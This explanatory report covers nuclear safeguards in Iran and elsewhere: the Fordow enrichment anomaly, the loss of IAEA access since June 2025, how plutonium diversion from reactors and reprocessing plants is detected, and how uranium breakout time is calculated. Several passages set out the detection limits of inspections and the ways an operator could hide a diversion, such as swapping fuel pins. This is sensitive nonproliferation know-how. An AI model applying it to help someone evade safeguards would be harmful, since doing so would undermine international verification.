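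Albright and colleagues worried that Iran might have tested a way to make nearly weapons-grade uranium without being noticed, or drawn off a small amount of it. They pointed out that Iran had reported earlier fluctuations at the Natanz pilot plant but not this one. They argued that if Iran really had not noticed it, Iran was running the cascades dangerously, with too little attention to the risk of an accidental chain reaction.

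They published this on 3 March 2023, before the IAEA had finished its inquiry. The agency held several meetings with Iranian officials, obtained operating data from the plant and checked them against its own measurements. On 30 March it told Iran that the information was "not inconsistent" with the Iranian explanation and that it had no further questions at that stage. According to its quarterly report of 31 May, the agency also found no indication that Iran had collected uranium enriched above 60% at Fordow. To confirm that nothing had been diverted, it still had to finish evaluating the yearly stocktaking that inspectors had carried out a few weeks earlier.

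"Not inconsistent" is a weak finding, because the data fit an accident but may also have fit a short experiment. Inspectors did not have to prove intent and did not try to in this case.

The IAEA wrote in February that the events at Fordow showed it could detect and report changes "in a timely manner". That claim is fair for the altered connection but less convincing for the particles. Iran suggested the spike might have happened in November, in which case inspectors took the sample that revealed it two months later.

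### No access since June 2025

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) reports that by 13 June 2025 Iran had accumulated an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, about ten significant quantities, and that inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. On 12 June 2025 the agency's 35-country Board of Governors had found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had failed to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations.

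Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The IAEA halted its fieldwork for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month (IAEA, 2025).

Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation, but in September 2025 it agreed with the IAEA in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the Board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities by November (IAEA, 2025). They had not returned to the bombed ones. Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the Board asked for a full account of its uranium stock. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and the IAEA stopped its remaining inspections. Inspectors returned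 to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in early June.

Later that month, a deal between the United States and Iran seemed to offer inspectors more access. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reported that Grossi believed the deal required access for inspectors, but that Tehran insisted key sites would stay closed until a final agreement. Vice President JD Vance announced on 22 June that Iran would let inspectors return. The Iranian foreign ministry ruled out visits to the damaged facilities the next day, according to Naharnet's *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect* (2026).

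Iran argues that safeguards designed for peacetime cannot continue unchanged during a war. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In August its atomic energy chief called for an agreed protocol for wartime inspections, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026).

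The IAEA accepts that the situation is unprecedented but says Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Four Western governments cited the agency's view that no technical or nuclear safety reason prevents inspectors from entering the bombed sites, in a statement published as the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). Iran has a real security concern, but the Cairo procedures had taken its concerns into account, and Iran abandoned those procedures after ten weeks.

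In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the step as largely symbolic, since China and Russia can veto sanctions. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported on 19 November that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr.

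Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began before they could. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report of 13 November 2026 in which the IAEA acknowledged that it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where the agency also thinks Iran keeps a significant amount of its most highly enriched uranium. The plant is one of Iran's 22 declared facilities, but inspectors have not seen it and do not have its design information. Under the early-notice rule that Iran stopped applying in 2021, Iran should have given the IAEA preliminary plans when it decided to build the plant.

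Satellite images are a poor substitute for an inspection. In early 2026, the IAEA used commercial images to identify damaged entrance buildings at Natanz and regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, but the images did not show what the vehicles were carrying. Iran's entire stock of uranium enriched to 60% amounts to about 650 kg of uranium hexafluoride. One truck could carry that much, leaving aside the weight of the containers.

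Iran's history supports the view that measurement depends on access, but some kinds of access matter more than others. Between 2021 and 2025, inspectors worked without much of the deal's extra equipment and still caught the change at Fordow because they could enter the hall at short notice. Once they could no longer enter, they had only the last verified figures for Iran's uranium stock. The IAEA aims to detect diversion of highly enriched uranium in this form within a month, but by mid-November 2026 its inspectors had been unable to check Iran's stock for 17 months.

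If inspectors return, they can still measure the enrichment of any uranium Iran shows them, but the amount will be harder to interpret. If they find 400 kg of the 440.9 kg, they will have to work out whether the rest escaped during the bombing, lies under rubble or is somewhere else.

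## How would plutonium diversion from a power reactor be detected?

Inspectors would most likely notice a missing fuel assembly, a broken seal, or a recording of someone moving fuel outside the declared schedule. The plutonium in a power reactor is inside large metal fuel assemblies with serial numbers, which inspectors can count. This makes the Bushehr reactor, the only Iranian site they were still visiting in the autumn of 2026, much easier to check than a centrifuge plant. Inspectors can no longer count the assemblies once a reprocessing plant has chopped them up and dissolved the fuel in acid.

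### How time in the reactor changes plutonium

As ordinary uranium fuel burns, some of its uranium-238 turns into plutonium-239. *Observation of the Isotopic Evolution of Pressurized Water Reactor Fuel* (Bowden, Bernstein and colleagues, 2008) puts a reactor's plutonium output at up to several hundred kilograms a year.

While plutonium-239 stays in a reactor, many of its nuclei split, but others capture neutrons and become plutonium-240, then plutonium-241 and plutonium-242. The share of these heavier isotopes grows with time. Plutonium-240 makes up about a quarter of the plutonium in normal commercial spent fuel and less than 7% of weapons-grade plutonium. Weapon designers prefer to avoid it because it emits neutrons spontaneously, which can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. They can work around this, so the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg applies to both grades.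 The isotopic mix is useful mainly as evidence of how the operator ran the reactor.

Burnup is the energy that fuel has released per tonne. The average for a core over one period of operation is:

Burnup = thermal power × days of operation / tonnes of uranium

A reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat from 90 tonnes of uranium gets 15,000 megawatt-days of heat from each tonne in 450 days. An assembly that stays in the reactor for three such periods yields about 45,000 megawatt-days per tonne. Fresh fuel removed after 90 days would have yielded 3,000, and its plutonium would be close to weapons grade. Each assembly would also contain less plutonium than a normal spent one, so the operator would need more assemblies.

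A commercial operator has little reason to discard fuel that could still produce many times more electricity. Early or unusually frequent refuelling is therefore a warning sign, although it can have innocent causes, such as leaking fuel.

Inspectors can also use isotopes to detect a false declaration after reprocessing. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years, so the amount of americium shows roughly when the plutonium was last purified. In 1992, IAEA analysis of samples from North Korea indicated that the country had separated plutonium more than once, although it had declared doing so only once.

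### Refuelling with the reactor off or on

Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant and have to shut down for refuelling. An IAEA booklet from the 1980s describes a typical cycle of 12 to 18 months followed by a shutdown of about six weeks, in which the operator replaces between a fifth and a third of the fuel. Between shutdowns, inspectors can seal the heavy shield above the reactor vessel. To remove fuel early, the operator would have to stop the reactor, break the seal and lift the assemblies out. Inspectors would investigate an unreported shutdown, which would be hard to hide because a large power station would stop producing electricity.

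CANDU reactors, a Canadian design that uses heavy water, refuel while running. Remotely controlled machines push in fresh fuel bundles and take out used ones. The bundles are much smaller than light-water assemblies, and about 150 used ones contain one significant quantity of plutonium. Inspectors cannot seal the core or routinely count the fuel inside it, and the operator could remove fuel early without shutting down the reactor.

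If the operator kept the power constant but removed fuel at one-seventh of its normal burnup, the reactor would discharge seven times as many bundles. *Safeguards experience in the timely and unequivocable detection if irradiated fuel transfer* describes counters at the discharge ports that record each bundle. Cameras and radiation monitors cover other routes out of the reactor. The IAEA booklet put the resulting inspection effort at 40 to 50 person-days a year for a 600-megawatt CANDU, compared with 14 to 16 for a typical light-water reactor.

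A light-water reactor is easier to monitor, but a state could still use it to obtain plutonium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (2004) challenged the common view that such reactors pose little risk as long as reprocessing plants do not spread. Seals and cameras show that fuel is missing, but a state with a hidden reprocessing plant ready to run could separate the plutonium very soon afterward.

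### Counting and measuring the fuel

The IAEA's guidance for reactor designers covers two basic ways an operator could cheat: removing declared fuel, or making plutonium from undeclared uranium placed in or near the core.

Inspectors follow declared fuel through the plant. They count the fresh assemblies, read the serial numbers and test a sample with radiation detectors to check for dummy assemblies. After refuelling, they check the core before the operator closes the vessel. Cameras cover the pond where spent fuel cools, and temporary cameras can cover the refuelling itself. When fuel leaves the site, inspectors identify the assemblies and seal the transport cask. They can visit several reactors at the same time so that an operator can't hide missing fuel by borrowing some from another reactor.

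Undeclared uranium is harder to find this way, because every declared assembly would still be in place. The IAEA booklet gives the example of an operator who replaces the filler in a fuel assembly's guide tubes with rods containing uranium. To catch this, inspectors depend on seeing the rods go in or come out, or on finding changes to the plant that would make the swap possible.

If a camera fails, inspectors may have to verify the stock again. The booklet estimated that this would take two or three person-days at a light-water reactor and up to 30 at a CANDU.

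One quick way to check spent fuel is to look at it from above. Radiation from the fuel drives electrons through the water faster than light travels in water, which produces a blue and ultraviolet glow called Cherenkov light. A steel dummy with no radioactive material would not produce the same glow. *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Experience Verifying Spent Fuel* (Orton, Parise and colleagues, 2017) reports that a digital viewing device can check each assembly in a few seconds without moving the fuel. The water has to be clear and still, and the glow fades as the fuel ages.

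Gamma and neutron detectors provide a better check on burnup. Caesium-137, a fission product, builds up roughly in proportion to burnup and emits an easily recognised gamma ray. Most of the neutrons from normal spent fuel come from curium-244, which forms only after a long series of neutron captures. Neutron emission therefore rises roughly with the fourth power of burnup, so an assembly with half the normal burnup emits about one-sixteenth as many neutrons. Inspectors can place detectors on either side of an assembly and compare both signals with its declared burnup and cooling time.

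The declared burnup also has to agree with the reactor's power records. An operator who irradiated an assembly for three months but declared three years would have to falsify those records and imitate the radiation of fuel irradiated for the full three years. According to the IAEA guidance, though, the exact composition of spent fuel is hard to calculate and even harder to measure. Radiation detectors can reveal that an assembly's history differs from the declared one, but they cannot accurately measure how much plutonium it contains.

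### Finding missing pins

Counting fuel assemblies works only if they stay intact. Each assembly contains many thin rods, called pins, and some plants have equipment for replacing damaged pins. An operator could use that equipment to swap spent pins for dummies and return the assembly to its rack with the same serial number.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists estimated in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005) that about two spent assemblies from a pressurised-water reactor, the most common light-water type, contain one significant quantity of plutonium. A common design has 264 pins per assembly, so the operator would need to remove more than 500 pins. It could take all the pins from two assemblies, or one pin from each of more than 500 assemblies.

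Gamma tomography can reveal even the second method in some fuel. Detectors record gamma rays from many angles around an assembly, and a computer reconstructs a cross-section in which a missing pin appears as a gap. According to *A Prototype for Passive Gamma Emission Tomography* (2014), a prototype could detect a single missing or substituted pin in assemblies from boiling-water reactors and from the Russian-designed VVER-440. These assemblies are smaller than those in most large pressurised-water reactors, so fewer outer pins absorb the gamma rays from the inner ones.

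The IAEA has since authorised the method for inspections. *Application of Passive Gamma Emission Tomography* describes a five-minute underwater measurement that combines imaging with neutron and gamma counting and detects single missing pins "in many cases". The IAEA notes that the instrument can also check an assembly in a closed container, which the Cherenkov device cannot do. Tsuchiya, Sagara and Han are developing a version that uses neutrons, which escape from the middle of an assembly more easily than gamma rays (*Development of passive neutron emission tomography robust to its various inhibiting factors*, 2025).

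Checking for missing fuel pins matters most just before spent fuel goes into long-term storage. *Partial defect verification of spent fuel assemblies by PDET* explains that the IAEA requires a check for partly emptied assemblies before the fuel enters a dry cask or another place that inspectors cannot easily reach. After that, inspectors rely mainly on seals and cameras.

### How antineutrinos reveal what is burning

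All these checks are done on fuel before it enters the core or after it leaves. Fuel can also be monitored while the reactor is running by detecting the antineutrinos it emits. These nearly massless particles rarely interact with matter, so they pass straight through the reactor building, and an operator cannot block them.

When a uranium or plutonium nucleus splits, its fragments have too many neutrons to be stable, so they go through a series of radioactive decays that release about six antineutrinos per fission. A detector near the reactor contains a liquid or plastic that flashes when radiation passes through it. Very occasionally, an antineutrino hits a proton in this material, producing a positron and a neutron. The positron causes a flash at once, and the neutron causes another when a nucleus captures it. The pair of flashes distinguishes an antineutrino from most other radiation,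 although cosmic rays can produce similar pairs.

This reaction needs an antineutrino with an energy of at least 1.8 million electronvolts. Uranium-235 fissions produce more antineutrinos above that threshold than plutonium-239 fissions do, and their energies are higher on average. As a reactor uses up uranium-235 and makes plutonium, a growing share of its power comes from plutonium. The detector then counts fewer antineutrinos even if the power has not changed. Bowden and colleagues express the relation as:

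N = γ × (1 + k) × P

N is the number of antineutrinos detected per day, P is the reactor's thermal power, and γ is a constant that depends mainly on the detector and its distance from the core. The term k represents the effect of the fuel's composition, and it falls from zero after refuelling to about −0.1 by the end of the cycle. A detector that counts 400 antineutrinos a day at the start would therefore count about 360 at the end. The count jumps when the operator replaces some of the old fuel with fresh uranium. A jump in the middle of a declared cycle could mean the operator had secretly replaced spent fuel.

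Inspectors cannot tell a change in fuel from a change in power using the antineutrino count alone. Bowden and colleagues expected burnup to reduce the rate at the reactor they studied by about 0.5% a month, so a 2% reduction in power would look like four months of burnup. Inspectors would need reliable power records to correct for this. With a larger and more precise detector, they could instead use the antineutrino energy spectrum, which differs between uranium and plutonium.

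### What the detectors have measured

Researchers have tested the idea at reactors since the 1980s. The detectors in the table differ in size and purpose, and some belonged to physics experiments.

| Experiment | Detector mass | Distance from reactor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rovno, Ukraine | About 1 tonne | About 18 m | Followed power and burnup |
| SONGS1, United States | 0.64 tonnes | 24.5 m | Followed power, burnup and refuelling |
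| Daya Bay, China | 20 tonnes each | Hundreds of metres | Separated the uranium-235 and plutonium-239 spectra |
| PROSPECT, United States | About 4 tonnes | 7–9 m | Measured the spectrum above ground |

At Rovno, a Soviet group showed that the number of antineutrinos and their energies changed as the fuel burned. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) reports that the group also quickly detected when the reactor started or stopped.

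SONGS1 was a simpler detector meant to resemble something an inspector might use. It ran automatically in an underground gallery at the San Onofre power station in California. *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (2009) reports that it counted 564 events a day at full power and 105 with the reactor off. It could measure changes in power to within about 8% after one day and 3% after a week, according to *Reactor monitoring and safeguards using antineutrino detectors* (2008).

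The researchers had to average the results over 30 days to see the effect of burnup. Bowden and colleagues used 18 months of data that included a refuelling. The antineutrino detection rate fell by about 10% over a fuel cycle, as their model predicted. At the refuelling, the operator replaced fuel containing about 250 kg of plutonium-239 with fuel containing about 1.5 tonnes of uranium-235, and the rate rose by about 35 antineutrinos a day.

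They then simulated a secret replacement of fuel in mid-cycle. The detector could detect a jump of about 12 a day, roughly a third of the change at the real refuelling, if inspectors accepted a one-in-ten chance of missing it and a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm. The researchers estimated the overall sensitivity at about 100 kg of plutonium-239. This was impressive for such a small detector, but it is more than 12 significant quantities. An inspector counting fuel can notice one missing assembly.

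In November 2005, power station staff happened to move a neutron source closer to the detector, and some of its neutrons produced extra single flashes. The researchers found no increase in the paired flashes that can be mistaken for antineutrinos, but they noted that an operator could try to create those deliberately to interfere with the measurement. They suggested installing more neutron detectors to expose such an attempt.

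Daya Bay's team reported in 2017 that the antineutrino rate fell as plutonium's share of the fissions rose, and two years later it separated the spectra of uranium-235 and plutonium-239. These results support the physics behind inspections that don't rely on declared power records. But Daya Bay collected millions of antineutrinos from six reactors over several years, far more data than a prompt check of one core could provide. PROSPECT addressed a more practical problem by measuring antineutrinos above ground, where cosmic rays are much stronger. Its research reactor ran on highly enriched uranium, so the experiment measured a clean uranium-235 spectrum but did not test whether a similar detector could track plutonium in a power reactor.

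More recent work has mainly tried to make detectors easier to use and to find other applications. *A prototype reactor-antineutrino detector based on 6Li-doped pulse-shaping-discriminating plastic scintillator* (2025) describes ROADSTR, a prototype for mobile use above ground. In Brazil, the Neutrinos-Angra detector distinguished reactor-on from reactor-off periods despite standing at ground level, according to the *Latin American HECAP Physics Briefing Book 2025* (2026). *First Measurement of Neutrino Emissions from Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2025) reports that the Double Chooz experiment in France detected antineutrinos from spent fuel for the first time.

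Glaser, Goldston and Huber (2025), in *Detectability of Covert Fissile Material Production in Nuclear Fusion Reactors*, calculated that a fairly small detector could confirm the production of a few kilograms of plutonium in 30 days at a fusion plant. Such a detector would be far more sensitive than SONGS1, partly because a fusion plant has no declared uranium fuel whose antineutrinos would hide the signal. The result is only a calculation, and commercial fusion plants do not exist yet.

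### Would inspectors use an antineutrino detector?

The NNSA commissioned a study of this question in 2019. For the resulting report, *Nu Tools*, Akindele, Bowden and colleagues (2021) interviewed 41 experts, including inspectors, reactor designers and people who had worked on nuclear policy. The safeguards community saw no specific role for antineutrino detection at the vast majority of reactors the IAEA inspects. Inspectors were satisfied with counting fuel and using seals and cameras, and no one interviewed thought the need for continuous measurements of power or burnup justified the cost.

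A demonstration detector cost about $1 million to $5 million, while the IAEA spent about $100,000 on equipment per reactor site over five years. Akindele and colleagues concluded that a detector would be worth its price only if it replaced existing equipment and reduced inspection visits. Several of them, including Bowden, had spent years developing the technology, which makes their negative finding more convincing.

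Antineutrino monitoring becomes less cost-effective as the detector moves farther from the reactor. A detector at 100 m receives one-sixteenth as many antineutrinos as one at 25 m, but about the same background from cosmic rays. The operator might prefer the detector outside the fence, but inspectors would then need a larger one, possibly underground. The interviewees ruled out using antineutrinos to monitor a reactor without its owner's cooperation.

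The method's advocates argue that current inspections leave a gap because they do not directly measure the plutonium in the core. *Monitoring the Thermal Power of Nuclear Reactors* (2008) emphasises that the IAEA could control the detector without relying on the operator's declarations or making frequent visits. This is a good argument for using the detector to check whether a reactor is running, but SONGS1 still needed power records to estimate changes in plutonium.

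A stronger argument for a detector is that it could help after inspectors lose access. Akindele and colleagues write that a nearby detector could preserve or help recover knowledge of a core that cameras and seals had failed to cover. For example, when IAEA inspections in Iran stopped in February 2026, a working detector at Bushehr could have recorded whether the reactor shut down before inspectors returned in June. Like cameras, it would have needed electricity and protection from tampering.

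They also saw possible uses at new kinds of reactor and in future arms-control agreements. Some molten-salt reactors dissolve their fuel in the coolant, so there are no fuel assemblies to count. A new agreement might require a state to keep a plutonium-producing reactor shut, and verifying a shutdown with antineutrinos is much easier than detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium. But negotiators would want to see a complete system work first. The *Report of the Topical Group on Neutrino Applications for Snowmass 2021* (2022), part of a planning exercise by American particle physicists, accepts this condition, and projects such as ROADSTR are trying to meet it.

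### When fuel becomes liquid and powder

After a reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel, the plutonium is in liquids and later often in powder. An operator can divide these materials, mix them or remove small amounts from a pipe, so inspectors have to measure the plutonium instead of counting objects.

No one knows exactly how much plutonium arrives at a reprocessing plant in spent fuel, because the reactor operator can only calculate it. Plant staff first measure it accurately in a tank of dissolved fuel. Some plutonium never reaches that tank because it stays in the hulls (the metal tubes that held the fuel) or in solid particles that did not dissolve. Ehinger and Johnson (2009) explain in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* that these losses and poor reactor calculations create differences between the amount the reactor operator says it shipped and the amount the reprocessing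 plant measures.

Even measurements made in the tank can be wrong. At Rokkasho, a large reprocessing plant in northern Japan, engineers determined the liquid's level from the pressure needed to blow air bubbles out of submerged tubes. During testing, they found that sheaths around the tubes trapped the air and distorted the readings. The operator had to cut the sheaths away, at considerable cost. The same error could have affected every batch if nobody had noticed it.

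Measurement errors at a reprocessing plant are typically 1 to 2% of the measured amount, according to IAEA guidance. Rokkasho was designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing roughly 7,500 kg of plutonium. A 1% error in measuring that plutonium is 75 kg, more than nine significant quantities.

The amount that would have to disappear before accounting could reliably detect it is larger still. Lyman cites a calculation by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, based on a formula the IAEA used at the time:

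E = 3.29 × δ × A

E is the smallest loss that accounting should detect, δ is the relative measurement error and A is the amount of plutonium processed between stocktakings. The factor 3.29 sets the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing the loss at 5% each. For Rokkasho, with a 1% error and one stocktaking a year, Miller calculated that E is 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities. If only 8 kg were missing, the same test would raise an alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if nothing were missing.

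More frequent stocktaking would help because less plutonium passes through the plant between one stocktaking and the next. Miller found that weekly stocktaking could detect the sudden removal of one significant quantity. But Lyman estimates that a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, including preparation and cleaning, so a weekly schedule would leave almost no time to run the plant.

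Near-real-time accounting is a compromise in which the operator estimates how much plutonium is in the plant's tanks and pipes while the plant keeps running. Inspectors introduced it in 1991 at Tokai, Japan's older and smaller reprocessing plant. Ehinger and Johnson report that the operator lacked reliable figures for its measurement errors, and that some plutonium remained in pumps, pipes and evaporators where nobody could measure it directly.

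The IAEA therefore supplements the material balance with other checks. Its inspectors monitor solutions moving between tanks, use cameras and seals, and visit at short notice. Ehinger and Johnson were optimistic that these measures would work at Rokkasho. Lyman was doubtful, and wrote in 2005 that he had seen no claim that the plant's safeguards could meet the IAEA's detection goals. The additional checks could catch someone removing plutonium by an undeclared route even if the loss was too small to show in the accounts. They are less reliable if the operator can hide the removal within a normal process.

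### Plutonium that went missing on paper

In January 2003 Japan acknowledged that measurements at the Tokai plant since 1977 had found 206 kg less plutonium than reactor operators calculated the plant had received. Lyman describes the difference as about 25 significant quantities and nearly 3% of the calculated amount.

A few months later Japan reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kg, which was still more than seven significant quantities. It attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to hulls and 29 kg to the decay of plutonium into americium. All three explanations are plausible, and the case did not establish that anyone had diverted plutonium. But Lyman questioned how Japan could be so precise about the plutonium in waste and hulls, which is hard to measure.

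A leak at Thorp, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, tested plutonium accounting more directly, because the material had certainly left its proper place. A broken pipe had spilled dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium onto the floor of a sealed part of the plant. The plant's accounting staff found the first sign of the loss in March 2005, about eight months after the leak began, and took another month to confirm it. Accounting revealed the loss after several safety instruments had failed to detect it, but far too late for a system meant to detect the loss of 8 kg within a month.

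In 2001, the operator and Euratom, the European inspectorate, had described Thorp's near-real-time accounting as "fully operational". After the leak, the operator said the accounting system was not designed to track material that quickly. Nobody at Thorp was trying to deceive the accountants, but an operator diverting plutonium could also falsify samples or records. Lyman quotes the developers of Rokkasho's safeguards as saying that the most important condition for success was "open and full cooperation", which a state planning to make a bomb would be unlikely to provide.

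## How is breakout time calculated for uranium enrichment?

Breakout time is how long an operator would need, after deciding to break the rules, to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Analysts usually take this amount to be one significant quantity, about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. They estimate breakout time by dividing the enrichment work that remains by the work the available centrifuges can do in a day or a year. The estimate measures capacity, not intent, as the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) emphasises.

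### What separative work measures

A plant divides its feed into product and tails. The weight of the product is a poor guide to how much work the centrifuges have done, since a kilogram at 90% takes far more enrichment than a kilogram at 5%. In 1941 the physicist Paul Dirac got round this by giving uranium a "value" that depends on its enrichment level. Separative work is the value of the product and tails together minus the value of the feed, as Barzashka and Oelrich, in *Separation Theory*, explain. SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)* gives the standard formula:

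Separative work = P × V(xP) + T × V(xT) − F × V(xF)

V(x) = (1 − 2x) × ln((1 − x) / x)

P, T and F are the kilograms of uranium in the product, tails and feed. The terms xP, xT and xF are the shares of uranium-235 in each, written as fractions, so 5% is 0.05. V is Dirac's value function, and ln is the natural logarithm. The result is in separative work units (SWU). These measure separation, not energy, so an inefficient machine may use much more electricity than a good one for the same number of SWU.

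Making 1 kg of reactor fuel enriched to 3.3% takes about 7.3 kg of natural uranium and 4 SWU if the tails still contain 0.3% uranium-235. Barzashka and Oelrich calculate that enriching a year's fuel for a large power reactor takes about 109,000 SWU. One significant quantity of 90% enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, takes 5,360 SWU. A plant just big enough to supply one reactor could therefore make material for about 20 bombs a year instead.

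### Why the first few per cent take most of the work

Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. To reach 90% enrichment while keeping all seven, a plant would have to remove about 992 of the others. It would have removed 860 by the time the uranium reached 5%, and 965 by 20%. Real plants lose some uranium-235 in the tails, and separative work doesn't rise in exact proportion to the atoms removed, but most of the work is still done at low enrichment levels.

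After the June 2025 strikes, Iran Watch, a website of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, published figures for the work needed to make material for five weapons. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Starting material | Work still needed | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 19,464 SWU | None |
| Uranium enriched up to 5% | 5,987 SWU | 69% |
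| Uranium enriched up to 60% | 560 SWU | 97% |

The Arms Control Association estimates that enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the work needed to reach weapons grade. This is why Iran's move to 60% in 2021 worried other governments so much, even though 60% looks far from the weapons-grade level of 90%. The same centrifuges would reach weapons grade about 35 times faster from a 60% stock than from natural uranium.

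### From work to time

The basic calculation is a division:

Breakout time = separative work still needed / (number of centrifuges × separative work per centrifuge per year)

The best-known result is the one-year breakout time under Iran's 2015 nuclear deal. *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (Heinonen, 2015) puts the work needed to produce one significant quantity from natural uranium at about 5,000 SWU. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, a defence of the agreement, describes 1 SWU per centrifuge per year as a reasonable average. At that rate, the 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges that the deal let Iran use for enrichment would take just under a year. The Obama administration's estimate also had to allow for Iran's permitted stock of low enriched uranium, which would shorten the time, and for how quickly Iran could reinstall the centrifuges it had put into storage.

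Two days before the bombing began, Lincy and Milhollin (2025) published a much more detailed calculation in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*. They counted about 16,500 centrifuges of four types at Natanz and Fordow, with a combined capacity of about 130 SWU a day. They calculated that, starting from 60% enriched uranium, one weapon would require 96 SWU and five would require 480. At 130 SWU a day, five would take a little under four days, which they reported as "within about one week" and called a theoretical minimum.

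| Who made or reported the estimate | Stock | Centrifuges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms Control Association, for the period before the 2013 interim deal | About 200 kg of uranium hexafluoride at 20%, plus a larger low enriched stock | More than 10,000 IR-1 | 2–3 months |
| Obama administration, for the 2015 deal | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at 3.67% | 5,060 IR-1 | About 12 months |
| Arms Control Association, range of estimates for June 2020 | 1,088 kg at 2–4.5% | More than 6,100 IR-1 and several hundred advanced machines | 3–6 months |
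| Albright and colleagues, February 2023 | Half of an 87.5 kg stock at 60% | Three cascades of advanced machines | 12 days |
| Lincy and Milhollin, May 2025 | 408.6 kg at 60% | About 16,500 of four types | Five weapons' worth in about a week |

The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *2025 Annual Threat Assessment* gave a similar estimate. It put the breakout time for a first device at "probably less than one week", but did not give the uranium stockpile or number of centrifuges behind that figure.

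These estimates are less comparable than they look in the table. Lincy and Milhollin assume 20 kg of 90% enriched uranium per weapon, well below the IAEA's significant quantity. Estimates also depend on how much uranium-235 the operator leaves in the tails. Leaving more means each kilogram of product takes less separative work but more feed. Barzashka and Oelrich found that one plant, fed with reactor-grade uranium, could make material for either 52 or 85 bombs a year, depending only on how much uranium-235 was left in the tails.

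Centrifuge performance is another source of disagreement. Analysts know the IR-1 well from more than a decade of IAEA reports, but have much less data on Iran's newer machines. In *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, Albright and Burkhard used computer simulations and Iranian operating data to address some of this uncertainty. They estimated a breakout time of 3.8 months for February 2020, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6 months.

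### What the calculation leaves out

A breakout estimate covers only the time needed to produce enough enriched uranium gas for a weapon. The state would still have to turn the gas into metal, shape it and combine it with the weapon's other parts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), US intelligence judged in 2015 that this other work would take Iran about a year, with some of it done during enrichment. A State Department official gave roughly the same figure in April 2022, when breakout time had fallen to as little as a week. On those official figures, breakout time had shrunk about fiftyfold, but the total time needed to make a bomb had hardly changed because building the weapon had become the slower task.

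Other estimates for building the weapon were shorter. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* reports that before the June 2025 strikes, US intelligence estimated Iran would need one to two weeks to enrich the uranium and at least three months to assemble a deliverable weapon. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days. These estimates differ partly because a deliverable weapon and a crude device are different things, which a headline giving only "time to a bomb" doesn't show.

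Most estimates also assume that the centrifuges work. In *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015), Crisis Group objected that these estimates leave out the technical problems that had troubled Iran's program for a decade. Reinstalling spare centrifuges also takes time, and carelessly installed ones tend to break. In response to a critic who expected Iran to use about 14,000 stored centrifuges in a breakout, Brookings pointed out that Iran had installed only about 11,000 in its two fastest years.

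A state would also have little reason to risk a war for a single untested bomb. If it wanted to test one and keep another, it would need at least twice the material. The usual breakout time, calculated for one bomb, is therefore too short as a forecast of what a government would do, although it remains a sensible worst case for an inspector.

### Did negotiators give it too much weight?

In 2015 members of Congress came to judge the deal mainly by the one-year figure. War on the Rocks published criticism of the focus on breakout as the "one defining metric" when monitoring and the ability to respond also mattered. *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2015), which opposed the deal, called the one-year figure "nominal" and reported little sign that Washington was demanding inspections strict enough to rule out a hidden stock of centrifuges.

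Crisis Group argued that there was little practical difference between breakout times of six, 12 and 24 months, since the United States could launch air strikes within days. It added that Iran's breakout time had been under six months for four years without Iran rushing to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb.

Defenders of breakout time treated it as a partial measure. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that it had helped negotiators set technical goals and been useful for "selling" the deal politically. Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked on President Obama's National Security Council, wrote that the one-year goal was meant to leave time for an international response.

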